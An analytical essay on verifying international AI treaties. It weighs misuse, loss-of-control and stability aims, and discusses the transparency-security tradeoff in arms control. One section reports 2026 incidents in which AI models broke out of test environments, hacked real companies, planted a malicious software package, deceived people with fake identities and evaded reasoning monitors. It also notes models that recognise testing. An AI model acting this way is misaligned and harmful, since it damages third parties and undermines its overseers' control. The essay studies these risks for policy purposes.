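# Conflicts between misuse, loss-of-control and stability aims in verifying AI treaties

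## Three aims for an AI treaty and what it means to verify one

An AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits or duties concerning the AI that they and their companies build and use. Verification is any process the parties use to check whether the others comply. Governments have verified agreements on missiles and nuclear material for decades, but work on verifying agreements about the most capable AI models is new. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of papers devoted to the subject between 2023 and 2025.

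States have at least three security reasons to want such a treaty. They may want to keep attackers from using AI to kill or sabotage on a large scale, to avoid creating systems that nobody can stop, or to keep great-power rivalry over AI from ending in a race or a war. A government can want all three without contradiction, but deciding what an inspector should look at is harder, because each aim calls for different evidence and different people should read the inspector's report.

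### How developers build and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run this data through a network of simple connected units for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, the training program adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called weights. Once training ends, anyone who copies the weights has the model. "Compute" means the chips and the processing they do, both during and after training.

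In post-training, developers refine the raw model with examples and with feedback on its answers, testing it between rounds. Some of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, including any harm it could help cause. At deployment, a company may run the model only for its own staff, sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

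Some of these stages are easier to observe from outside than others, which matters for a treaty. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of chips and a great deal of electricity, while copying one takes only a storage device. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that someone can make small changes to a published large model, and run it on a modest scale, for thousands of dollars on consumer hardware. Inspectors can therefore watch data centres to learn who is building dangerous models, but to learn who possesses them, they have to account for files that are easy to copy. The decisive tests also come only after training, when the developer may already be using the model in-house.

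Most proposals for verification start with compute. Training a model also requires data and algorithms, but people can copy both unnoticed, whereas chips are physical, countable and hard to hide in the numbers that frontier training requires. They also come from few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that TSMC alone manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

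### What a verifier can do

The prover is the state that shows it is complying, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks. In most treaties each state is both. Harack and colleagues sensibly assume that each state will try to demonstrate its own compliance while looking for ways around the rules.

The verifier's most tractable task is checking declared activity, meaning AI work that the prover has reported. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking whether the report is true and checking whether the reported activity complies with the rule. A state might lie about which training run produced a model, or it might openly report a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody notices.

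Undeclared activity is harder to verify. A prover could run a secret project on chips inside a data centre that inspectors already know about, or in one they don't. Baker and colleagues consider only violations that take thousands of high-end chips for several months, because sampling and approximate measurement may not distinguish smaller ones from noise. Within that limit, a state complies if all its declared large-scale use obeys the rules and it has no undeclared large-scale use. A cheating state will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even superb inspection of declared sites adds little to a treaty with poor means of finding hidden ones.

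Harack and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but it can hardly show that no team anywhere on its territory is working on one. Counting chips helps. If other states know that a country owns a million advanced chips, and it can account for the work of 950,000, a hidden project has at most 50,000 to draw on, plus any the country has secretly made or smuggled in.

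The verifier can also gather its own intelligence from satellites, intercepted communications and informants, without the prover's consent. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century could do without cooperative inspection because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. AI is harder to observe, since a satellite can photograph a data centre and its power lines but cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods alone cannot reliably verify rules on AI. Intelligence is more useful for deterring false declarations, because a government that under-reports has to fear that the other side already knows the truth.

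### The three aims, with a sample rule for each

A verifier can check only what leaves observable traces, so it cannot verify a promise to develop AI responsibly or not to seek dominance. Each aim needs a rule about something measurable, but that rule can leave out much of the aim. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on training computation or on a test score may fail to capture the policy goal behind it. In that case, confirming that a state obeys the limit reveals very little about whether the goal is being met.

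The misuse aim is to keep people or states from using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A sample rule for this aim, the *release rule*, would permit wide release of a frontier model only after it has passed weapons-related tests, to address misuse by customers, and its developer has secured the weights against theft. Counting chips is poorly suited to verifying either requirement. Baker and colleagues leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies largely outside their scheme, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even in small-scale use, which most of their methods would miss.

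The loss-of-control aim is to prevent the creation or release of AI systems that humans can no longer correct or stop, which could cause harm even if nobody intends it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the report, these scenarios require a system that has the necessary capabilities, tends to use them against human control, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour or that AI will never acquire the capabilities.

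A sample rule here, the *training ceiling*, would forbid training any model with more than an agreed amount of computation. The rule is blunt because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may show only how a model behaves during tests. Someone who worries about that will want to prevent the model from being trained at all. However, a ceiling would also forbid large models that would have been harmless, and it would allow increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

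The stability aim is to keep AI development from provoking an arms race, a preventive attack or a sudden shift in the balance of power. It concerns what states do out of fear of one another. Harack and colleagues describe two routes to war. A race can become so expensive and threatening that a state would rather fight than continue it, and a state that sees a rival about to pull far ahead may attack while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win.

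Some analysts doubt that a decisive lead is possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against an AI far smarter than people, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues answer that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. If that is right, stability depends more on what each government can see of the other than on the true balance between them.

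The sample rule for stability, the *no-hidden-lead rule*, forbids either state from gaining a sudden decisive lead without the other seeing it. It permits a lead that grows openly and slowly enough for the other side to respond without force. It is the vaguest of the sample rules. Without an agreed measure of a decisive lead in AI, inspectors would have to rely on proxies such as chip stocks, the size of training runs and test results, and they would need updated figures often.

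Some cases fall under more than one aim. A government that uses AI to attack another's power grid commits misuse and also damages stability. A person could deliberately instruct a model to escape oversight, which is misuse that results in loss of control. It helps to sort such cases by what a rule has to prevent: the harmful act, the uncontrollable system, or the other government's alarm.

| | Misuse aim | Loss-of-control aim | Stability aim |
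|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rule | Release rule: no wide release until the model passes weapons-related tests and its weights are secure | Training ceiling: no training above an agreed amount of computation | No-hidden-lead rule: no sudden decisive lead unseen by the other state |
| Whom the rule guards against | Terrorists, criminals, hostile states, thieves of weights | Any developer, one's own included, that builds a system it cannot control | The rival government, and rash reactions to it on one's own side |
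| What inspectors must check | Test results, security of the weights, who has access | All large-scale training, undeclared training above all | Total compute, the largest projects, current capabilities and their rate of change |
| Cost of one missed violation | Anything from slight harm to mass casualties; nobody can recall stolen weights | Possibly irreversible, for the violator as much as for everyone else | Small if the lead is modest and comes to light in time; grave if it is decisive |
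| Who may see the findings | A few vetted specialists; for everyone else, pass or fail | All parties, and safety researchers who could avoid the same mistake | The rival government, quickly, without details that would help it copy or attack |

How strict the checking has to be depends largely on how much harm a missed violation could do. States have accepted weak verification where they thought cheating would not hurt them much. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues say this is partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. The great powers thought chemical weapons had more military value, and did not agree to ban them until they had solved the verification problem, which took decades.

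Nuclear inspectors also consider breakout time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb. The shorter it is, the more often they must inspect. Similar reasoning applies to the no-hidden-lead rule. A hidden lead takes time to grow, so frequent inspections can partly make up for imperfect ones. Whether the training ceiling allows similar leeway depends on whether one oversized run could produce a system beyond control, which is disputed. If it could, the verifier needs near-certainty that no undeclared run exists. If disaster would require all three of the conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to come together after training, other safeguards have a chance to work and the verifier can accept more doubt.

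Deciding who may see the findings is difficult for a different reason. Information that proves compliance can also help a rival in a conflict, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff.

### Conflict and mere difference

Two aims make *opposed demands* when one requires disclosing information that the other requires hiding. For example, the misuse aim is a reason to share the detailed results of a test of a model's biological-weapons skills with only a few specialists, while the stability aim is a reason to let the rival government know what the model can do.

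Two aims have *opposed effects* when a rule that serves one worsens the risk the other is meant to reduce. For example, if a couple of countries lock away the weights of the best models, this may keep the weights from terrorists but also convince an excluded state that those countries will soon be able to dominate it.

The remaining case is *mere difference*, where two aims need separate tools and using the tool for one aim does not harm the other. For example, auditing a company's protection against theft is a different job from counting chips, and a treaty can fund both.

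The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Money and staff can resolve a mere difference. Technology may resolve opposed demands, if a device can confirm that a model passed a test without revealing anything else to the verifier. Even a perfect device of this kind would not resolve opposed effects, because the rule itself causes them, whether or not anyone learns a secret. States would have to choose another rule, compensate the loser, or decide which aim comes first. Some clashes may come only from the rules chosen, not from the aims themselves, and a different rule for the same aim may avoid them.

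### The testing incidents of 2026

A run of accidents in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which aim an event concerns. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

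All three cases came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, attacked it and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

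More cases followed. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access by design in this test. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that a UK agency also found that models from two firms had adopted fake identities and deceived people on their own. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service during testing. In September Anthropic added a fourth case of its own, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

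Suppose the security company had been in a country that regards the developer's home state as a rival. Its investigators would have found malware from an account with a throwaway email address, and stolen credentials that were later used in an intrusion.

They could have read this as misuse by a criminal or terrorist group that had hired or stolen a capable model. There was precedent for such misuse. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by hostile users, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. On this reading, the victim state would ask who had access to the model and whether anyone had stolen the weights.

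They could have suspected a loss of control, and the September assessment gives that suspicion some support. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers called the faults biased reasoning and recklessness. By the strict definition, though, nobody had lost control. In each case, a single copy of a model stuck to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide its actions, and nobody had to struggle to regain control. The incidents are evidence about what models tend to do, which is one of the three conditions for loss of control.

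Or they could have seen the intrusion as a rival's attack. Harack and colleagues stress that states often cannot tell who is behind a cyber operation, and a guilty government would also claim that its model did it by accident during a test. An innocent government would have to prove that none of its agencies had ordered the intrusion, which again means proving a negative.

The developer held almost all the evidence that could distinguish these readings, and even the developer took time to interpret it. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. By September it had found misalignment, and it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. A foreign government with only its own server logs would have been much less able to judge. It would also not have found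 a clear treaty violation. The models were being tested, so the release rule did not apply, and a training ceiling limits how developers make a model, regardless of what the model does later.

All three relations between aims appear in the episode. The release rule calls for tests of dangerous skills, and developers run such tests without the usual safeguards to learn what a model can really do. In these cases the tests produced intrusions that a rival could have mistaken for an attack, which is an opposed effect. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. If so, this clash is avoidable. OpenAI's case is less reassuring because its models broke out of an isolated environment.

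Publishing full transcripts of the runs would do most to reassure a suspicious government, but it would also reveal working attack methods and the victims' secrets. In July Anthropic promised to publish only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations affected. It later gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an investigation. Cutting test sites off from the internet serves a different purpose from counting chips or guarding weights, but it doesn't interfere with either, and it would have helped however the runs are interpreted.

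Baker and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish an accident from a deliberate violation by a government. A host state can reasonably be expected to notice violations on its territory before foreigners do, so prompt reporting counts in its favour, while silence is suspicious. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July, which would have satisfied a duty to report promptly after discovery. But the earliest of those intrusions dated from April, the January case surfaced only in August, and the two victims that the company had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. A rival would want the reporting deadline to run from the intrusion itself, which requires monitoring that works while a test is running. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which read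 a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the whole episode as a simulation.

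## Why openness that reassures a rival can also endanger the state that opens up

Arms-control negotiators have had to choose how much to reveal for a century, and deciding how much of the 2026 test transcripts to publish was a new version of that choice. An inspector who enters a missile plant to check that it makes no banned missiles will also see the permitted ones, and may notice which building the plant most depends on.

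Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security tradeoff is the main obstacle to limiting arms. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its militaries in 2016. Rivals who can foresee where an arms race will leave them could agree on that outcome at once and save the money, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole answer, because a state can make cheating visible by letting the other side look wherever it wants. They therefore try to explain why states so often refuse to allow this.

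### How the model works

Two states bargain over something they both want, worth 1 in each period. One, the arming state, can build up its forces. The other, the monitor, watches for this and can respond at any time by invading, launching limited strikes, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. Coe and Vaynman treat all these responses as a single costly action that ends the bargaining. I will call this action "conflict", though it includes sanctions and arming.

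In each period the monitor either starts a conflict or offers the arming state a share. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and may then invest secretly in arms. The investment is costly and may fail. If it succeeds, everybody knows, and the arming state can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, the monitor may still discover the attempt. Discovery is unlikely while the arming state is closed, because the monitor has only its spies and satellites, and more likely when the arming state admits inspectors or reports on its own activities.

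When a state opens up, inspectors may learn things that improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict and worsen the arming state's, and the monitor cannot bind itself not to use them. Coe and Vaynman prove that without such leaks, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state could open up so far that the monitor would notice any arming at once and respond as it would have without a treaty. The monitor would risk nothing by trying the deal, and both sides would avoid the expense of arming and the damage of conflict.

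With leaks, a deal based on openness has to meet two conditions. One sets a floor under the level of openness. The arming state must do better by complying than by arming secretly while the inspectors are there:

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here δ is the discount factor (how much a payoff next period is worth today), λ the chance that arming succeeds, k its cost, and t the chance that an open state's failed attempt is discovered. N is the arming state's payoff once armed, and P is its payoff if the monitor catches and punishes it. S is the surplus, the value that punishment would destroy. The left-hand side is the reward for honesty that the arming state could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

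The other condition sets a ceiling. The monitor must prefer the deal to exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and the arming state must prefer it to shutting the inspectors out and then arming:

1 + δM + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Q] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the monitor's value from conflict with an open opponent, and Q is the arming state's value with no deal. The left-hand side is the sum of the least each state would accept, and the right-hand side is the total value available to share. As leaks raise M, that sum eventually exceeds the total. A deal exists only if some level of openness is high enough to reassure the monitor but low enough to keep the sum within the total.

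### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. An attempt to arm reduces the arming state's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.3. If it succeeds, the arming state gets 8 of the 10. If conflict breaks out while the arming state is closed, the monitor gets 4.5, the arming state gets 3, and the remaining 2.5 is lost. Spies and satellites detect a failed attempt with probability 0.1.

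Without a deal, these two states end up in conflict. If the monitor tolerated the arming, the arming state could expect about 5.3, and the monitor would insist on at least the 4.5 it could get by fighting. Those shares add up to about 9.8, but the repeated cost of arming leaves only about 9.5 to divide.

A deal without inspections also fails, because the temptation to cheat, 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 3) − 0.2 = 1.15, exceeds the deterrent, 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) × 2.5 = 0.83. For it to work, spies and satellites would have to catch about 30 percent of failed attempts instead of 10 percent.

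Now suppose the arming state opens up and detection rises from 0.1 to t. The leaks shift s(t − 0.1) of conflict value from the arming state to the monitor, so s measures how much each gain in detection gives away. With s = 1, the floor condition becomes

0.9 × 2.5 × (0.3 + 0.7t) ≥ 0.27 × (5 + t − 0.1) − 0.2

which holds once t reaches about 0.34. The ceiling condition reduces to 8.9 + 0.9s(t − 0.1) ≤ 10. With s = 1 this holds even for perfect detection, so any level of openness from 0.34 upward will do.

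With s = 3.3, there is no deal because the floor, about 0.56, is above the ceiling, about 0.47. The arming state would still cheat at 0.47, and at 0.56 the two states' minimum claims add up to about 10.3, more than the 10 they have to share.

| Leak rate (s) | Floor: least detection that deters cheating | Ceiling: most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | None | Yes |
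| 1 | 0.34 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 3.3 | 0.56 | 0.47 | No |

Leaks lower the ceiling and also raise the floor, because a monitor that has learned a lot can insist on a bigger share. That leaves less to reward the other side for honesty. The value of being armed matters too. With s = 2, raising it from 8 to 9 moves the floor to 0.67 and the ceiling to 0.56, so a deal that was comfortably available is no longer possible. With no leaks, a deal is still possible at 9. Even moderate leaks could therefore rule out a treaty on a technology that might give its owner a decisive advantage.

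Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of the basic model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, though they note that false alarms make any deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying. In the paper's online appendix, both states can arm and both can inspect, which is closer to the position of two AI powers. A deal then requires the tradeoff to be mild for both states, a stricter condition than in the basic model.

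### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear work before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

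To establish whether Iraq still had banned weapons, inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. Meanwhile the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like the palaces and the Office, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying about what the inspectors might reveal. Senior Americans took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman reject the common explanation that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran, relying on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for a bluff and plenty against it.

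Inspection can harm a state by revealing its weakness to a friend, as well as by revealing targets to an enemy. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. A country could turn civilian aircraft factories to military production and expand its army quickly through conscription, so limits on either would have needed inspectors. The Allies knew that inspection could work because they had imposed it on defeated Germany. France wanted it for any wider agreement, but Britain refused. British stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, a friendly power, which would have learned that Britain's promise to defend it was worth very little.

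The superpowers understood the problem from the start. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the two sides discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers. The United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want inspectors in their own warhead plants either. SALT I, signed in 1972, succeeded without inspections because satellites had improved. It limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman write that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse and give them the moral high ground. In AI talks, a state's demand for openness might likewise be a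 poor guide to how much openness it would accept.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging case, because the negotiators eased the tradeoff. The missiles moved around on trucks and could escape satellites, so the United States at first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but later decided it could not accept its own proposal. For one Soviet factory, the two sides eventually agreed on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of a permitted missile made there. Soviet leaders decided that the army's objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. Some violations would still have escaped detection, but both governments thought the remaining checks were good enough.

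Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The figure shows that their cases are important, but not that leaks caused 40 percent of all arming, since the superpowers would surely have spent heavily on weapons even with perfect inspectors. The cases are persuasive because the documents show officials explicitly weighing the tradeoff. However, Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a few negotiations cannot show how often the same worry decided the outcome elsewhere.

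### Why some technologies are harder to inspect safely

Two features of a technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability and integration in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), help explain where the floor and ceiling lie. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When the two look alike, a state can pass off military use as civilian, and the other side needs closer inspection to catch it. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When it is used widely, an inspector who examines it can learn about much more than the treaty covers.

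Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 weapon technologies on both features and compared the results with the history of attempts to control them.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspections leak a lot, but states can often do without them. Example: warships |
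| **Military use looks like civilian use** | States need close inspection but can tolerate it. Example: production of nuclear fuel | The "dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 |

Nuclear inspections are intrusive because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States accept them because inspecting a reactor reveals very little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

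The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, which fall in the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could double as weapons. It also considered inspections of those systems too risky because of what they would disclose. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. An attempt to add one in the 1990s met opposition from the American drug industry, which feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

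A technology can move from one cell of the table to another. Early civilian rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and stayed above ground, and American intelligence could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe give this change much of the credit for SALT I, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. The two explanations are hard to separate because the silos and the satellites used to count them arrived at about the same time. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to verify by changing how they build and deploy it, even without better sensors.

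### What an AI inspector could learn

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and that any evidence of a system's purpose will lie deep in its code, which states will not want to show. They develop the argument in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). There they reject an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because its inspectors could not stay inside a narrow, isolated industry as nuclear inspectors do. They mention that Anthropic had already put a version of Claude, which it also sells to businesses and the public, on a Top Secret network so that the American nuclear security agency could test it.

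I would treat this as a serious warning, but not a finding about AI treaties in general. *Dual Use Deception* covers stand-alone weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is how its authors later describe AI. Its argument also applies best to treaties that ban military uses and allow civilian ones. A training ceiling would apply to every large model, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option for the interwar years. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked the ban without inspectors, but they would have lost the economic benefits of trucks and cars. A training ceiling would also mean giving up economic benefits, which some countries may find just as unacceptable.

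Even under a rule that ignores purpose, an inspector could learn much more than whether the state is complying. Baker and colleagues list weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the AI industry's most sensitive information. A rival that already has chips could use better training algorithms to build a stronger model on the same hardware. Coe and Vaynman count an arms race as a form of conflict, so such a leak raises the monitor's conflict value even if war is out of the question.

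Inspectors might also discover how capable the models are. A government that has exaggerated its progress would be in Britain's position in the 1930s, with its weakness exposed. If its models are much better than the rival thought, the rival may panic. Test records and usage logs could also reveal which agencies use a model and for what, from planning supply routes to finding flaws in foreign software.

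Inspections could also help a rival attack a state's AI facilities. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state might use force to stop a rival from winning the AI race. It could target data centres, chip factories, power stations or the researchers themselves, with methods ranging from missiles to quiet sabotage. An inspector who has walked around a data centre may know where its power and cooling would be easiest to disable. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, and that this information would help someone planning a cyberattack even in peacetime.

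How much an inspection endangers the inspected state depends on what its rival already knows. Harack and colleagues observe that the tradeoff disappears if the rival's intelligence services have already discovered everything the inspection would accidentally reveal. The location of a huge commercial data centre is therefore probably a minor secret, because satellites can see it. Its internal layout is more sensitive, and the location of a small military cluster is more sensitive still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps just by checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring equipment. This would leak very little, but it would not help find a hidden military project, which is what a nervous rival would worry about most.

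Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accepted a gap like this. The deal let inspectors thoroughly monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice because access to the bases might have helped the United States pick targets, and Iran might not have been able to safely sign a deal with perfect transparency. An AI treaty could likewise open commercial data centres and exempt military ones. But making a nuclear bomb also requires fissile material, which inspectors could watch for at the civilian sites. A military data centre with enough chips might need nothing further from the civilian sector, so exempting it would leave a much larger gap.

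### Why the stability aim suffers most

Verification can leak sensitive information under all three aims, but when the aim is to prevent misuse or loss of control, the verifier mostly doesn't need that information. To check compliance with the training ceiling, it needs to know whether any run exceeded the limit, and in principle it could learn nothing else. Some advocates of a pause argue that the tradeoff between openness and security is milder for superintelligence. Confidential computing, which lets someone check a computation without seeing its contents, is one attempt to keep the unneeded information hidden.

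The no-hidden-lead rule works only if each government learns how capable the other's AI is and how quickly it is improving, and a war planner would want the same facts. No device can filter out the sensitive information, because the rule exists to disclose it. A state could round its figures or delay them, but its rival would then be less able to tell whether the state was approaching a decisive lead.

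The stability aim therefore makes opposed demands. Suppose a government that is ahead opens its AI program to scrutiny. Its rival no longer has to imagine the worst, which is good for peace, but it also learns how much time it has before the gap becomes decisive, and perhaps which sites it would have to hit to close the gap. Mueller argues more generally in Kreps and colleagues that openness about AI development may reduce a rival's suspicion and hostility but tends to increase the rival's ability to attack. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the lead. The no-hidden-lead rule works best when the lead is small, because disclosure then reassures the rival, whereas disclosing a large lead confirms the fear that the rule was supposed to relieve.

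States could reduce this danger by regulating how they use AI rather than what AI they have, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for AI generally. Governments might agree not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems, for example, and watch for attacks instead of inspecting laboratories. This would avoid most of the leaks, but they admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. The approach is therefore a poor fit for a rule about decisive leads, because by the time a government used such a lead, its rival might no longer be able to respond.

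### The case that secrecy is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her essay for Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before very advanced AI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend and so assume the worst. Her precedent is the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962 the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore like AI development to go quickly and in view of others. (Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks the speed is itself a danger because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Her case for openness doesn't depend on the case for speed.)

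West Germany's experience in the 1960s supports her. According to Vaynman and Volpe, its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspections for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that they were not secretly building a bomb, which gave it less reason to attack. In this case openness made the inspected state safer. Coe and Vaynman's model can hardly produce that result except as part of a bargain, because they assume that openness never improves a state's position in a conflict. But the inspections covered West Germany's civilian nuclear industry, which revealed almost nothing about its army. If inspectors had been allowed to see military plans, its officials might have reached a different conclusion.

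Kreps also asks for less openness than a strict treaty would need. She proposes that states publish test results, estimates of computing power and descriptions of models, but keep the designs and training data private. These disclosures leak little, so they are unlikely to endanger the state that makes them. It is less clear that they reveal enough to reassure a rival. A government can publish honest results for its commercial models and keep a better one secret, and the more decisive the hidden model could be, the less the published results will reassure anyone. Kreps also acknowledges that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Her proposal is therefore most convincing as a first step between rivals who each hold something back.

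Harack and colleagues are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe about treaties too. They expect workable tradeoffs for most of the agreements they examine, because the tradeoff is less severe when the disclosed information is more specific, and digital checks can be much more narrowly targeted than a person walking around a factory. They even describe monitoring hardware that could report on chips without revealing their location. Vaynman and Volpe mostly have in mind inspectors who read code, so the disagreement is largely about whether monitoring hardware can be built that both sides can trust. If it can, I think Harack and colleagues have the stronger argument for rules with a yes-or-no answer, but the hardware would help much less with the no-hidden-lead rule.

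Coe and Vaynman mention a lower-tech remedy, a neutral body that sees everything but tells each side only whether the other has complied. A state could infiltrate such a body, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. A state might also fear that a biased body would keep quiet about the other side's cheating. For AI, the neutral body would be an unusually attractive target for spies because it would hold every party's secrets.

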